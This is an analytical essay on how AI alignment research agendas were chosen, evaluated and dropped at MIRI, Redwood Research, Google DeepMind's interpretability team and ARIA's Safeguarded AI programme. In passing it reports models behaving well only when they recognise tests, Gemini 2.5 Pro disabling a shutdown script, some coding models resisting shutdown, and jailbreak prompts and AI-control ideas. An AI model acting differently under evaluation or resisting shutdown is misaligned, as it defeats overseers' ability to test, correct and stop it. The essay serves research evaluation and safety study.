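There are serious arguments on the other side. Very few people could have judged the research, and most of them either had some connection with MIRI or held a competing view of alignment. Christiano, for instance, had collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy favoured newer results in its 2016 review partly to avoid this conflict of interest. An evaluator trained to study organisations would have had to rely on the researchers' own opinion of the mathematics, which in 2018 was sincere and very hopeful.

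An expert evaluator would have given the funder only one opinion, and the 2016 reviews show how unreliable a single opinion can be. Two qualified academics read the same paper and differed widely on how hard it was. One of them found gaps in the proof, and Soares found what he considered a mistake in the review. If the paper had been secret and the funder had heard from only one reader, the funder would not have known which opinion it was getting, and nobody else could have corrected that reader's mistakes.

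An evaluator who sat in on Soares and Yudkowsky's meetings would probably not have learned why the private research failed. Both men knew everything about that research, and after nearly four years Soares could not explain the failure.

The evaluator might also have spoiled the conditions that MIRI wanted. Its researchers had made their work private partly to stop thinking about how their ideas would look to other people, and they would especially not have wanted an observer who reported to their main donor. Staff in Cambodia told their evaluator less once they thought he worked for USAID. MIRI might have accepted an evaluator who reported only on milestones and showed the researchers each report first.

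An embedded evaluator could have credibly told Open Philanthropy whether MIRI was making the progress it expected, a large improvement on "steady progress", but not whether the research would make AI safer. To judge that, the funder would have needed at least two specialists of its own choosing to read the private work under a confidentiality agreement and write their opinions separately. Donors who had not chosen those specialists would still have had to take the verdict on trust.

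If a group will not allow such a review, the funder is relying on its own judgment of the people. That can be reasonable, and it was part of the case for the grant in 2016. But the funder should say so, and should not treat praise for older, published work as an evaluation of the new research.

The funder could also ask for a technical account when a private agenda ends. MIRI might have objected that its ideas were still risky to publish, or that some staff were still trying to rescue them, but a few outside specialists could have read the account in confidence. They might have been able to tell which of Soares's three explanations was right and, if the theory was at fault, warn other researchers against the same approach.

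## Redwood Research: two early agendas dropped after experiments

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has been much more open than MIRI about why its research fell short. It began working on alignment in mid-2021 and moved away from its first two agendas within about two years. Its third agenda has gone much better. The earlier pivots may have been wise, but the third agenda's success is poor evidence that they were.

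Much of this account comes from Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026. Shlegeris helped start Redwood, and Greenblatt joined at the end of 2021. They are frank about their mistakes, but they spoke after they knew how things had turned out. For at least the first project, readers can compare their memories with papers and posts from the time.

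### An AI that should never write about an injury

A powerful AI system might behave well millions of times and then do something catastrophic in a situation its developers never tested. One possible remedy is adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on those inputs. Redwood wanted to know whether this could nearly eliminate failures, and used injuries in fan fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model would add a sentence to a story, and a second model, the classifier, would block any sentence in which somebody got hurt. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* presented the project as a direct experiment on whether an AI can learn the boundaries of a human category from examples.

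In September 2021, Redwood said its first goal was to build a classifier so good that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of getting a description of an injury past it.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The team trained a first classifier on about 166,000 passages that contractors had labelled, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The team also set a strict threshold, so the system blocked any sentence that scored above roughly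 0.2%.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious passages missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless passages blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

A random sample of about 100,000 passages contained 2,447 injurious ones, and the classifier missed only two of them. That is impressive, but the classifier achieved it before any adversarial training, mostly because of a strict threshold that blocked a quarter of the harmless passages without making the stories noticeably worse. Two misses are also too few to measure the failure rate well, and the true rate could easily be three times as high. Adversarial training doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, which is a real gain but far from making failures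 impossible to find.

Redwood's first announcement called the work progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive AI. A reader asked in the comments whether the project had worked at all, given that it had only doubled the effort of an attack. In September 2022 the project's leader, Daniel Ziegler, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022) that the announcement had been "too positive" and that the team had fallen "well short" of its target. Using the tool, a colleague had needed about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. This was a blatant miss, even though the colleague had written the final sentence himself, which is easier than getting the story-writing model to produce it.

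Ziegler gave several explanations for the results. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. He suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of those attacks. Because poor choices like these could explain the results, he did not think the project had shown that adversarial training fails either. The report was about as candid as funders could ask for, but other researchers still did not learn whether the approach can work.

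Shlegeris now says Redwood was competing with the AI company Anthropic for staff and felt pressure to "project strength and project competence". He recalls that the most helpful critic was Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder. An embedded evaluator might have raised the same objection before publication. Readers and a funder were able to raise it within months because Redwood had published its figures.

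In his post, Ziegler announced an improvement to the agenda, not a pivot. He was still excited about adversarial training, and the team would move to simpler tasks that a computer could check. The team stopped this work after several more months because they had made less progress than they wanted.

### Testing explanations of what a network does

Redwood had started its second agenda before it knew how the first would turn out. In late 2021 its leaders decided that the injury project had gone pretty well, a judgment Shlegeris now calls "perhaps a little premature". They split the staff between that project and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Anthropic had shared promising unpublished work, and Paul Christiano, who had proposed the injury project, thought the plan was reasonable. Shlegeris also thought the work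 would suit his strengths in mathematics, which is the reason he most regrets.

Researchers in the field had no standard way to check an explanation of how a network works. *Causal Scrubbing* presented Redwood's method for doing so. Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher claims that part A of the network checks the first number, part B checks the second, another part combines the two results, and nothing else matters. If that is right, part A's output for 5, 6, 7 should be interchangeable with its output for 8, 0, 4, because both inputs start with a number above 3.

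The tester therefore runs the network on the first input but swaps in part A's internal value from the second. Any part that is irrelevant according to the explanation can take its value from a random input. The tester makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, over many inputs, and measures how well the network still does its task. If the explanation is right, performance should hardly change. A large drop means the network relies on something missing from the explanation.

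Other researchers often tested the importance of part of a network by setting its value to zero. That can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a drop in performance may only reflect the disruption. Swapping in values from real inputs largely avoids this problem. Passing the test still doesn't prove an explanation is right, because some wrong explanations can also pass.

When Redwood applied the test to explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, the scores were unimpressive, which Shlegeris says "kind of shook us a little". Greenblatt tried to work out how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He picked this question because the choice matters a lot to a model's performance, whereas many researchers pick behaviour that looks easy to explain. He found a mess of overlapping rules of thumb, some of which partly cancelled others, and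 no simple way to write them down. Most of that work was never published, so outsiders can examine the scrubbing method but little of the other evidence that changed Redwood's mind.

The leaders also asked what interpretability would be for, and for most of the uses they could think of, they found an easier route that did not need a detailed explanation of the network. Shlegeris remembers growing more sceptical in about December 2022, during a week's break in an interpretability training programme that Redwood was running. Greenblatt says they were already much more pessimistic before the programme began. An evaluator would have asked why Redwood was about to teach dozens of junior researchers a method its leaders were losing faith in. There may have been a good answer, such as finding out faster whether the method worked, but neither man mentions a stopping rule.

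Redwood scaled the work back in 2023, but the agenda produced research that others valued, notably a detailed account of how a language model predicts which name should complete a sentence.

### The anonymous critique

In March 2023, when Redwood had dropped one agenda and was dropping the other, an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long critique of the organization. The critique is valuable because it was written before anyone could judge the pivots by the work that followed.

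By the critics' count, Redwood had received about $21 million, including $20 million from Open Philanthropy. About a third of the total was for an office shared by several AI safety groups. The critics thought Redwood had produced some useful research, but too little for the money and staff time. They compared it with an academic centre at Berkeley that had less than a third of the funding, but admitted that both had similar numbers of people working on alignment, which makes the comparison look less damning.

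Some critics of Redwood blamed at least two "unnecessarily disruptive research pivots" partly on a lack of senior machine learning researchers. Several people lost their jobs in each pivot. But the critics had seen other groups get stuck on a mediocre agenda, so they also praised Redwood's leaders for being willing to change course.

The critics complained more harshly about management, describing job trials that lasted up to four months, dismissals with little warning, and a high rate of burnout. Readers could not check these accounts because they came from current and former staff whose confidentiality the critics had to protect. Redwood had seen a draft and sent corrections. It also privately disputed the critics' claim that its leaders did not prioritize work culture and diversity.

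Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, defended its choice of problem. He thought the critics' method would make any ambitious programme look bad early on, because it is always easy to say afterwards that a failed idea was bound to fail. He faulted the execution, saying the team should have been able to give up on its simpler experiments after one or two months instead of several. The critics replied that they did not object to the choice of problem either.

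Others debated the critique itself. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* argued that people accused of poor research or bad character should be able to face their accusers. Oliver Habryka, replying to Omega in *Omega's Shortform*, strongly disagreed with the criticisms but wanted more people to examine organisations this way. Omega had spent at least 50 hours on the critique and conceded that reviewers from outside Redwood would have caught some of its errors.

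Redwood's leaders have since conceded more about the research than Steinhardt did. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they should have started with small projects that would teach them something quickly, and Shlegeris says their plan to double the technical staff every six months was foolish. Greenblatt attributes many of the interpretability mistakes to "just generically not being very good researchers". They say much less about how Redwood treated its staff.

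The critics also worried that Open Philanthropy was too close to Redwood to judge it. One of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board, many of its staff worked in Redwood's office, and some people at the two organisations had personal relationships. A commenter answered that a responsible funder often takes a board seat. A funder that close can see problems early, as Karnofsky did with the injury project, but its staff will find it harder to turn down the next grant.

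### A question at the end of a meeting

Redwood grew to about 20 people, including interns, by mid-2022, then shrank to four full-time staff by the time it wrote up its next big project. Shlegeris describes the group in 2023 as "a little bit lost". Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals would beat simpler methods, but kept finding that simple methods did better than expected.

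The new agenda came out of a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. She suggested spending the last 20 minutes discussing what they would do if they had to align powerful AI systems right away. Shlegeris had been giving talks on that question for years, but this time Greenblatt kept working on it, first for two weeks and then for a couple of months. They noticed that most of their promising ideas were ways to limit the harm a model could do even if it was misaligned and working against its developers, an approach they called AI control. A developmental evaluator might well have asked Cotra's question, but in this case an employee of the funder asked it.

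The first control study took about four months. Afterwards, Shlegeris and Greenblatt considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies to put the ideas into practice. They stayed. At one point they were the only two left, but Redwood had 12 full-time employees by the time they recorded the podcast. Other researchers have also taken up control, including a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Shlegeris said that friends at Open Philanthropy seemed to think he should be more confident of getting funding than he was. All this shows that control has persuaded people, but it is harder to establish whether control would contain a powerful system that was trying to cause harm.

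### Judging the pivots without the ending

Control was not among Redwood's reasons for dropping either of its first two agendas, because it had not yet worked out the idea.

| Decision | What Redwood knew at the time | What became clear later |
|---|---|---|
| Start interpretability (late 2021) | The injury project seemed to be going well, and an adviser approved of the plan | The injury project missed its goal |
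| Stop adversarial training (after September 2022) | The classifier still missed blatant injuries, and months of simpler experiments had yielded little | Anthropic built robust classifiers in a broadly similar way |
| Scale back interpretability (from about December 2022) | Existing explanations scored badly, and most uses had an easier solution | Control was a better use of Redwood's time |

Both decisions to stop look reasonable based on the middle column alone. The decision to start interpretability work is the weakest, because Redwood committed half its effort to a second agenda before it had properly tested the results of the first.

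The outcomes in the right-hand column are a bad guide to whether Redwood was right to stop adversarial training, because they support opposite verdicts. The success of control makes stopping look wise, but the success of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" makes it look like a mistake. These classifiers, which stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous answers, have a lot in common with the injury project, and Greenblatt thinks Redwood perhaps should have built something like them in 2022 or 2023. Redwood can't claim much credit for Anthropic's success. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic whether the injury paper had helped, and learned that it had helped little, if at all.

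The pivots probably helped the control agenda. They freed Greenblatt's time, and both men learned from the failures to try the simplest method first. But the conversation with Cotra could have happened a year earlier, or never. If it had never happened, Redwood might have closed, but its reasons for leaving interpretability would have been just as good.

Shlegeris says Redwood also "got really lucky" when the control work began, with a setting that turned out to be easy to study. The follow-up study, in a more realistic setting, took 16 or 17 months, about four times as long as the first. One success after two disappointments is weak evidence of how well a group chooses agendas.

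This account also comes from people who stayed at Redwood. Some of the staff who left were especially keen on interpretability and might tell it differently. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who both stayed, draw different lessons. Shlegeris thinks Redwood should largely have skipped interpretability and thought harder about how AI was likely to develop. Greenblatt partly agrees, but puts more weight on bad research habits and wonders whether Redwood has now become too wary of ambitious projects. If habits were the main problem, a better-run team might have got further with the same agenda, and the failure is weaker evidence against interpretability than Redwood's leaders came to believe.

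A programme officer reviewing Redwood in early 2023 could have judged it fairly without waiting for its later work on control. Redwood was right to stop the injury project but took too long to do so, it had hired too fast, and its case against interpretability was plausible but mostly unpublished. For a fuller judgement, the officer would have needed a decision log from December 2022 with the scrubbing scores, the uses Redwood had considered, and its plan for the following year. That plan would have been vague, which a funder should know before deciding how much to give.

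## Google DeepMind's interpretability team: a change prompted by practical tests

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published the kind of evidence that Redwood mostly kept private. In March 2025 the team reported that its main line of research had performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical task, and that it was giving that research lower priority. In December it also gave up its old ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The researchers chose the test, ran it, and decided what the result meant for their own work, without a separate evaluator.

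### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These were hard to interpret one neuron at a time because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so the concepts overlap.

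A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to separate the concepts again. It has a large dictionary of possible features, which researchers call latents. The SAE rebuilds each list of activations by adding together a few latents at different strengths. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many latents. Ideally, each latent then stands for one thing a person can recognise, such as a question mark or a violent threat. Researchers do not have to label these concepts beforehand, so an SAE might reveal something in a model that they had not thought to look for. Some hoped that SAEs would lead to a complete and accurate account of what a model computes.

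The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with a given number of latents. But nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check the latents against, and nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE was useful.

### A test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all members of the team, reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible. They chose the task of recognising harmful user requests, even disguised ones.

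The simple method was a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high. It learns the weights from prompts that people labelled harmful or harmless. The SAE version did the same with a handful of latents instead of all the activations.

The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe that can use every activation may rely on accidental patterns in the training data, such as punctuation, and restricting it to a few meaningful concepts should reduce the opportunity to do so.

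The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some of the harmful prompts used jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into complying, for instance by asking it to play a character in a coming-of-age show. To make harmless prompts that looked harmful, the team took dangerous requests and asked only how many words they contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training prompts.

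| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kinds | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the linear probe (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Performance lost if it reads the original SAE's rebuilt activations | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Performance lost with an SAE given extra training on chats | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The linear probe was almost perfect on every set of prompts. A probe using a single SAE latent could not even fit the training prompts. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The lower rows of the table suggest that this is partly because the SAE loses some information about harmful intent when it reconstructs the activations.

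SAEs were useful for finding faults in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences between the sets before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

### The decision to do less

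Smith and colleagues called these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", but they also had evidence from other studies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simple methods on many datasets and found no consistent advantage. It also found that simpler methods could match SAEs at finding faulty data. This was only partly independent confirmation, since two of the DeepMind team were co-authors. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, but the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

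Other groups had got poor results using SAEs to make models forget things or to steer their behaviour. The DeepMind team put most weight on the overall pattern, reasoning that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The earlier literature had looked more encouraging, but researchers had published surprisingly few negative results, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*.

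The team therefore paused its work on improving SAEs but kept them as a tool. It planned to explore other work, such as comparing models with each other and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. It also said it might return to improving SAEs if it saw an especially important and tractable question about them, or significant progress on their main flaws. Few of the groups in the earlier cases wrote down such conditions when they changed course, and having them in writing makes the decision much easier to review later.

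The team had lost confidence in one method of interpreting the concepts inside models, but it still expected that interpreting them would help make models safe, so this was not yet a pivot. By September, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was telling the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead.

### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

The team changed its agenda in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) set out a new way of choosing projects. The team would now work directly on problems that someone must solve for artificial general intelligence to go well, whether or not the solution required understanding how a network works.

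The team begins a project with what it calls a North Star, a safety goal that researchers usually can't test yet because it concerns future systems. The team then chooses a proxy task that it can test on a current model and that should show whether it is getting closer to the goal. Before accepting a proxy, the team asks whether success on it would make them believe they had made progress.

Their main example is from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. The North Star here is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested,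 and the proxy task is to stop this model from doing so. The best method used a direction the researchers derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

The team also tries the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it had been told both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. The researchers added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model complied every time. This confirmed the explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the extra line.

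The team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks, for projects that start from curiosity and have no proxy task, and aims to drop an idea if it shows no promise by then. When time is up, the researchers look for a practical test of what they have found, preferably after talking to somebody outside the project. They may extend the limit once, for another fixed period. Nanda and colleagues say that without such limits people can waste many months on a problem because it is interesting.

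The team applies the same criticism to their own SAE work. They write that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, they learned little about whether SAEs could do what the team hoped, because they were measuring the wrong thing.

### Researchers as their own evaluators

Much of what the team did would be familiar to a developmental evaluator. It collected evidence for a decision it had to make, questioned its goal as well as its methods, and changed its criteria for success when it changed its agenda. The conversation with an outsider at the end of two weeks resembles the evaluator's habit of calling for a pause. But the two-week periods serve different purposes, since Patton's limits how long a team waits to hear about a result, while DeepMind's limits how long it explores before it must have something to show.

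The larger difference is that nobody was assigned to question the team. This mattered less in March, because the researchers had spent a year on SAEs and had good reason to hope for a better result. Outsiders could also examine the argument, since the team published its predictions, data sizes and scores. However, part of its unfamiliar test set came from an internal Google dataset.

The December announcement deserves more suspicion because in it the team was praising the approach it had just adopted, which it said had "already shown itself to be more promising". The team offered case studies, including the one from Anthropic, but didn't say how many projects it had tried under the old and new approaches or how many had produced something that others used. An evaluator could have compiled those counts in a few days, and could also have asked team members in private whether Google wanted more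 useful results. The team raised this question in the announcement and answered that it has plenty of autonomy. That may well be true, but a team under pressure would probably write the same thing.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers can easily rationalise whatever they are doing, because the future could go in so many ways that nearly any project would matter in at least one of them. Ngo wants researchers to state the beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs prove false. The DeepMind team did this with its prediction about unfamiliar prompts. This is harder with a belief like "pragmatic work is more likely to make AI safe", which no experiment in the next few years is likely to refute.

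An evaluator might have helped most in early 2024, before the team had a decision to make, by asking what it would do differently if the SAEs' error fell by half. Asking this takes no expertise in neural networks. The researchers' later account suggests that they would have struggled to answer, which might have led them to run the practical test some months earlier.

### What one task can show

The large supply of labelled examples in the harmful-intent test favoured the linear probe. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied to the study that interpretability has most to offer where such examples are impossible to get. For example, it is hard to label whether a model is giving the answer it believes or the answer it thinks people believe, because the two usually look the same. A linear probe needs those labels, unlike an SAE. Someone replied that they doubted the problem would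 often arise in practice if researchers put serious effort into making the data.

Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the labellers'. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would still score lower on this test, even though someone trying to predict the model's behaviour needs to know that concept. The commenter suggested testing instead whether an SAE could predict that the model was about to refuse a request.

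Smith and colleagues had raised similar doubts. They were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or their SAEs might have missed the relevant concepts, in which case better SAEs might have worked. They could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

So the test alone was a poor basis for dropping the method, as the team acknowledged. The team answers the objection by pointing to poor results on several tasks. Later evidence has been mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a test on artificial data with known true features. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. This strongly supports the team's view that it had been using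 the wrong measure. However, *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website, mentions a newer paper in which SAEs outperformed simple methods at steering, a task they had earlier done badly on.

### Would Galileo have passed?

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, responded to the December announcement with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He accepts that practical work is urgent but fears that researchers will stop asking what thinking is. His example is Galileo, who showed the Venetian senate in 1609 that his telescope could pick out ships long before they were visible to the naked eye. The senators doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been working on the big scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed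 and edited the post.

Ngo made a sharper version of the complaint in a comment on the announcement, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse work if they had considered only plans that might produce useful results within ten years. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March study, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

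Nanda and colleagues concede that the objection might be right, and say their team is divided on it. They want some researchers to continue with basic science, but think too many already prefer it because it is more fun. They describe the time limit as a prompt to decide consciously whether to go on. Researchers can make several two-week attempts at a hard problem, using different approaches.

An example from Nanda and colleagues shows a possible drawback of a strict limit. A project under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the character. Nanda and colleagues accept that the project might have gone nowhere if it had needed a proxy task from the start. They think Lindsey's group can work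 under looser rules because it has unusually good judgment and early access to new models. That is plausible, but most research groups would like to believe that they have unusually good judgment too.

Foundational work can also have its own tests. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that researchers should keep aiming for a full understanding of neural networks, and proposes measuring progress with Redwood's scrubbing method or a successor to it. Every existing explanation scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work up to the stricter ones. There has been progress on the weaker measures. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in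 models it trained to be easy to understand. A critic in the comments thought full understanding was impossible for any human but still wanted most of this research to continue.

A funder could therefore ask an ambitious group for evidence every few months without requiring a practical application. The group would have to show that its explanations were getting more accurate or passing harder tests. The funder would still have to decide whether a perfect explanation of a small model was worth paying for.

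### The neurons may have been readable

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the reason for building SAEs. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

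Cammarata also helped produce the early evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things, and he now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. The neuron for cats and cars was apparently responding to a V shape found in both. He attributes many of the other mixed responses in that early network to design flaws that later networks do not share.

Others had been moving in this direction. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that ordinary neurons describe a model's workings as compactly as SAEs do. Anthropic researchers found in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

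Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and some researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Understanding individual neurons also isn't enough to understand a model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, and someone trying to explain its behaviour would have to follow all of them at once.

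If Cammarata is right, the DeepMind team was right to do less work on SAEs, but partly for a reason it did not know. The team had found that SAEs did not work well enough, whereas Cammarata's findings suggest that they were largely unnecessary. As with Redwood's pivots, later findings can't show whether the decision was sound at the time. Cammarata's findings also give some reason to doubt the December pivot, because full reverse-engineering looks less hopeless if researchers can start from the neurons themselves.

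They do not overturn the result on harmful prompts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, roughly as SAEs had. They needed no training or labels, and they did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, which is closer to the kind of task Marks had in mind.

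The 2025 study compared SAEs with linear probes, so it could not have revealed that a third option, the neurons themselves, was better than everyone thought. Cammarata reached that conclusion by spending many months going back over old evidence, with no guarantee of a useful result. He says that he and Chris Olah had published only one circuit as an example of superposition, and that he never saw another. It would have taken a specialist to notice that the example was wrong, but an evaluator with no technical training could have asked how many examples there were.

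## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: a funder that changed its own plan

Redwood and the DeepMind team changed course mainly because of their own results, but the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) did so because AI companies were making faster progress than it had expected. ARIA is a British public body that backs ambitious research with a high risk of failure. In autumn 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award, almost a third of the budget of its alignment programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme began in 2024 with £59 million and is due to end in late 2027.

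### Safety proofs for a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, starts from a weakness in AI testing. Developers can try thousands of prompts, or pay experts to provoke bad behaviour, and still know little about the prompts nobody tried. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted guarantees that covered every situation within a defined range. ARIA compared these guarantees to the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

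He called the proposed safeguard a gatekeeper. For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, and people audit it.
2. They write a specification of safe behaviour. A typical one has the form "if A is true at time t₀, the probability that B is true at time t₁ lies within this range", where A might be normal demand and B a blackout.
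3. One AI system learns to run the grid, and another searches for a proof that the first meets the specification.
4. A small program checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that found it, because the checker is simple enough for people to verify.
5. Where the proof fails, a more cautious backup system takes over.

The guarantee applies only to the model of the grid. If the engineers forget to model how a heatwave raises demand and weakens power lines at the same time, the grid can still black out even if the proof is valid.

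Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and aimed each one at a common objection.

| Technical area | Objection | What the programme would demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world | A tool for writing models and specifications that experts in a field can use without being mathematicians, and a proof checker |
| 2. Machine learning | An AI system that provably meets a specification could not compete economically | A system that controls something important in simulation, with proven safety limits and better performance than uncertified rivals |
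| 3. Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation using one in its real operations |

ARIA offered £14.2 million for the software in the first area, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and reserved £18 million for a single non-profit to do all the work in the second. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had funding for early work in the third area by April 2025.

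The theory of change went beyond electricity grids. Dalrymple thought people saw AI with safety guarantees as 30 years away and worth about 3% of what unrestricted AI could earn. His game-theoretic model suggested that if a successful programme changed those perceptions to 13 years and 6%, the main AI powers would find it rational to agree to use the most advanced AI only with such guarantees. These figures were modelling assumptions, but they made it unusually clear what the programme was supposed to change.

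### Cancelling the award

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals for the £18 million, asked for up to 50 pages on research plans, security and governance by 1 October 2025. Applicants also had to show that other funders had promised at least £3.6 million. ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, though anyone could apply.

Dalrymple describes what happened next in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Close to the deadline, he told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that they would probably select nobody. Four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and measurements by the evaluator METR showed the same trend. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the skills that the new non-profit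 was supposed to develop. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

Dalrymple had already concluded that the award was probably pointless, but he says it had not occurred to him that he could stop the selection so late. A question from somebody outside the programme team made him realise he could, much as a question from Ajeya Cotra had led Redwood to change direction. An embedded evaluator could have asked the same thing, perhaps some weeks earlier, when the applicants still had most of their 50 pages to write.

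The interview doesn't mention how many teams applied or whether ARIA offered them any compensation. Stopping early was still kinder than reading all the proposals and rejecting them all.

It also omits the forecast that the models had beaten, so an outsider can't tell how large the surprise was or whether a smaller one would have led to the same decision. A 2025 benchmark gives Dalrymple some support on software. In it, general-purpose models had to write code for more than 12,000 specifications and prove that the code was correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

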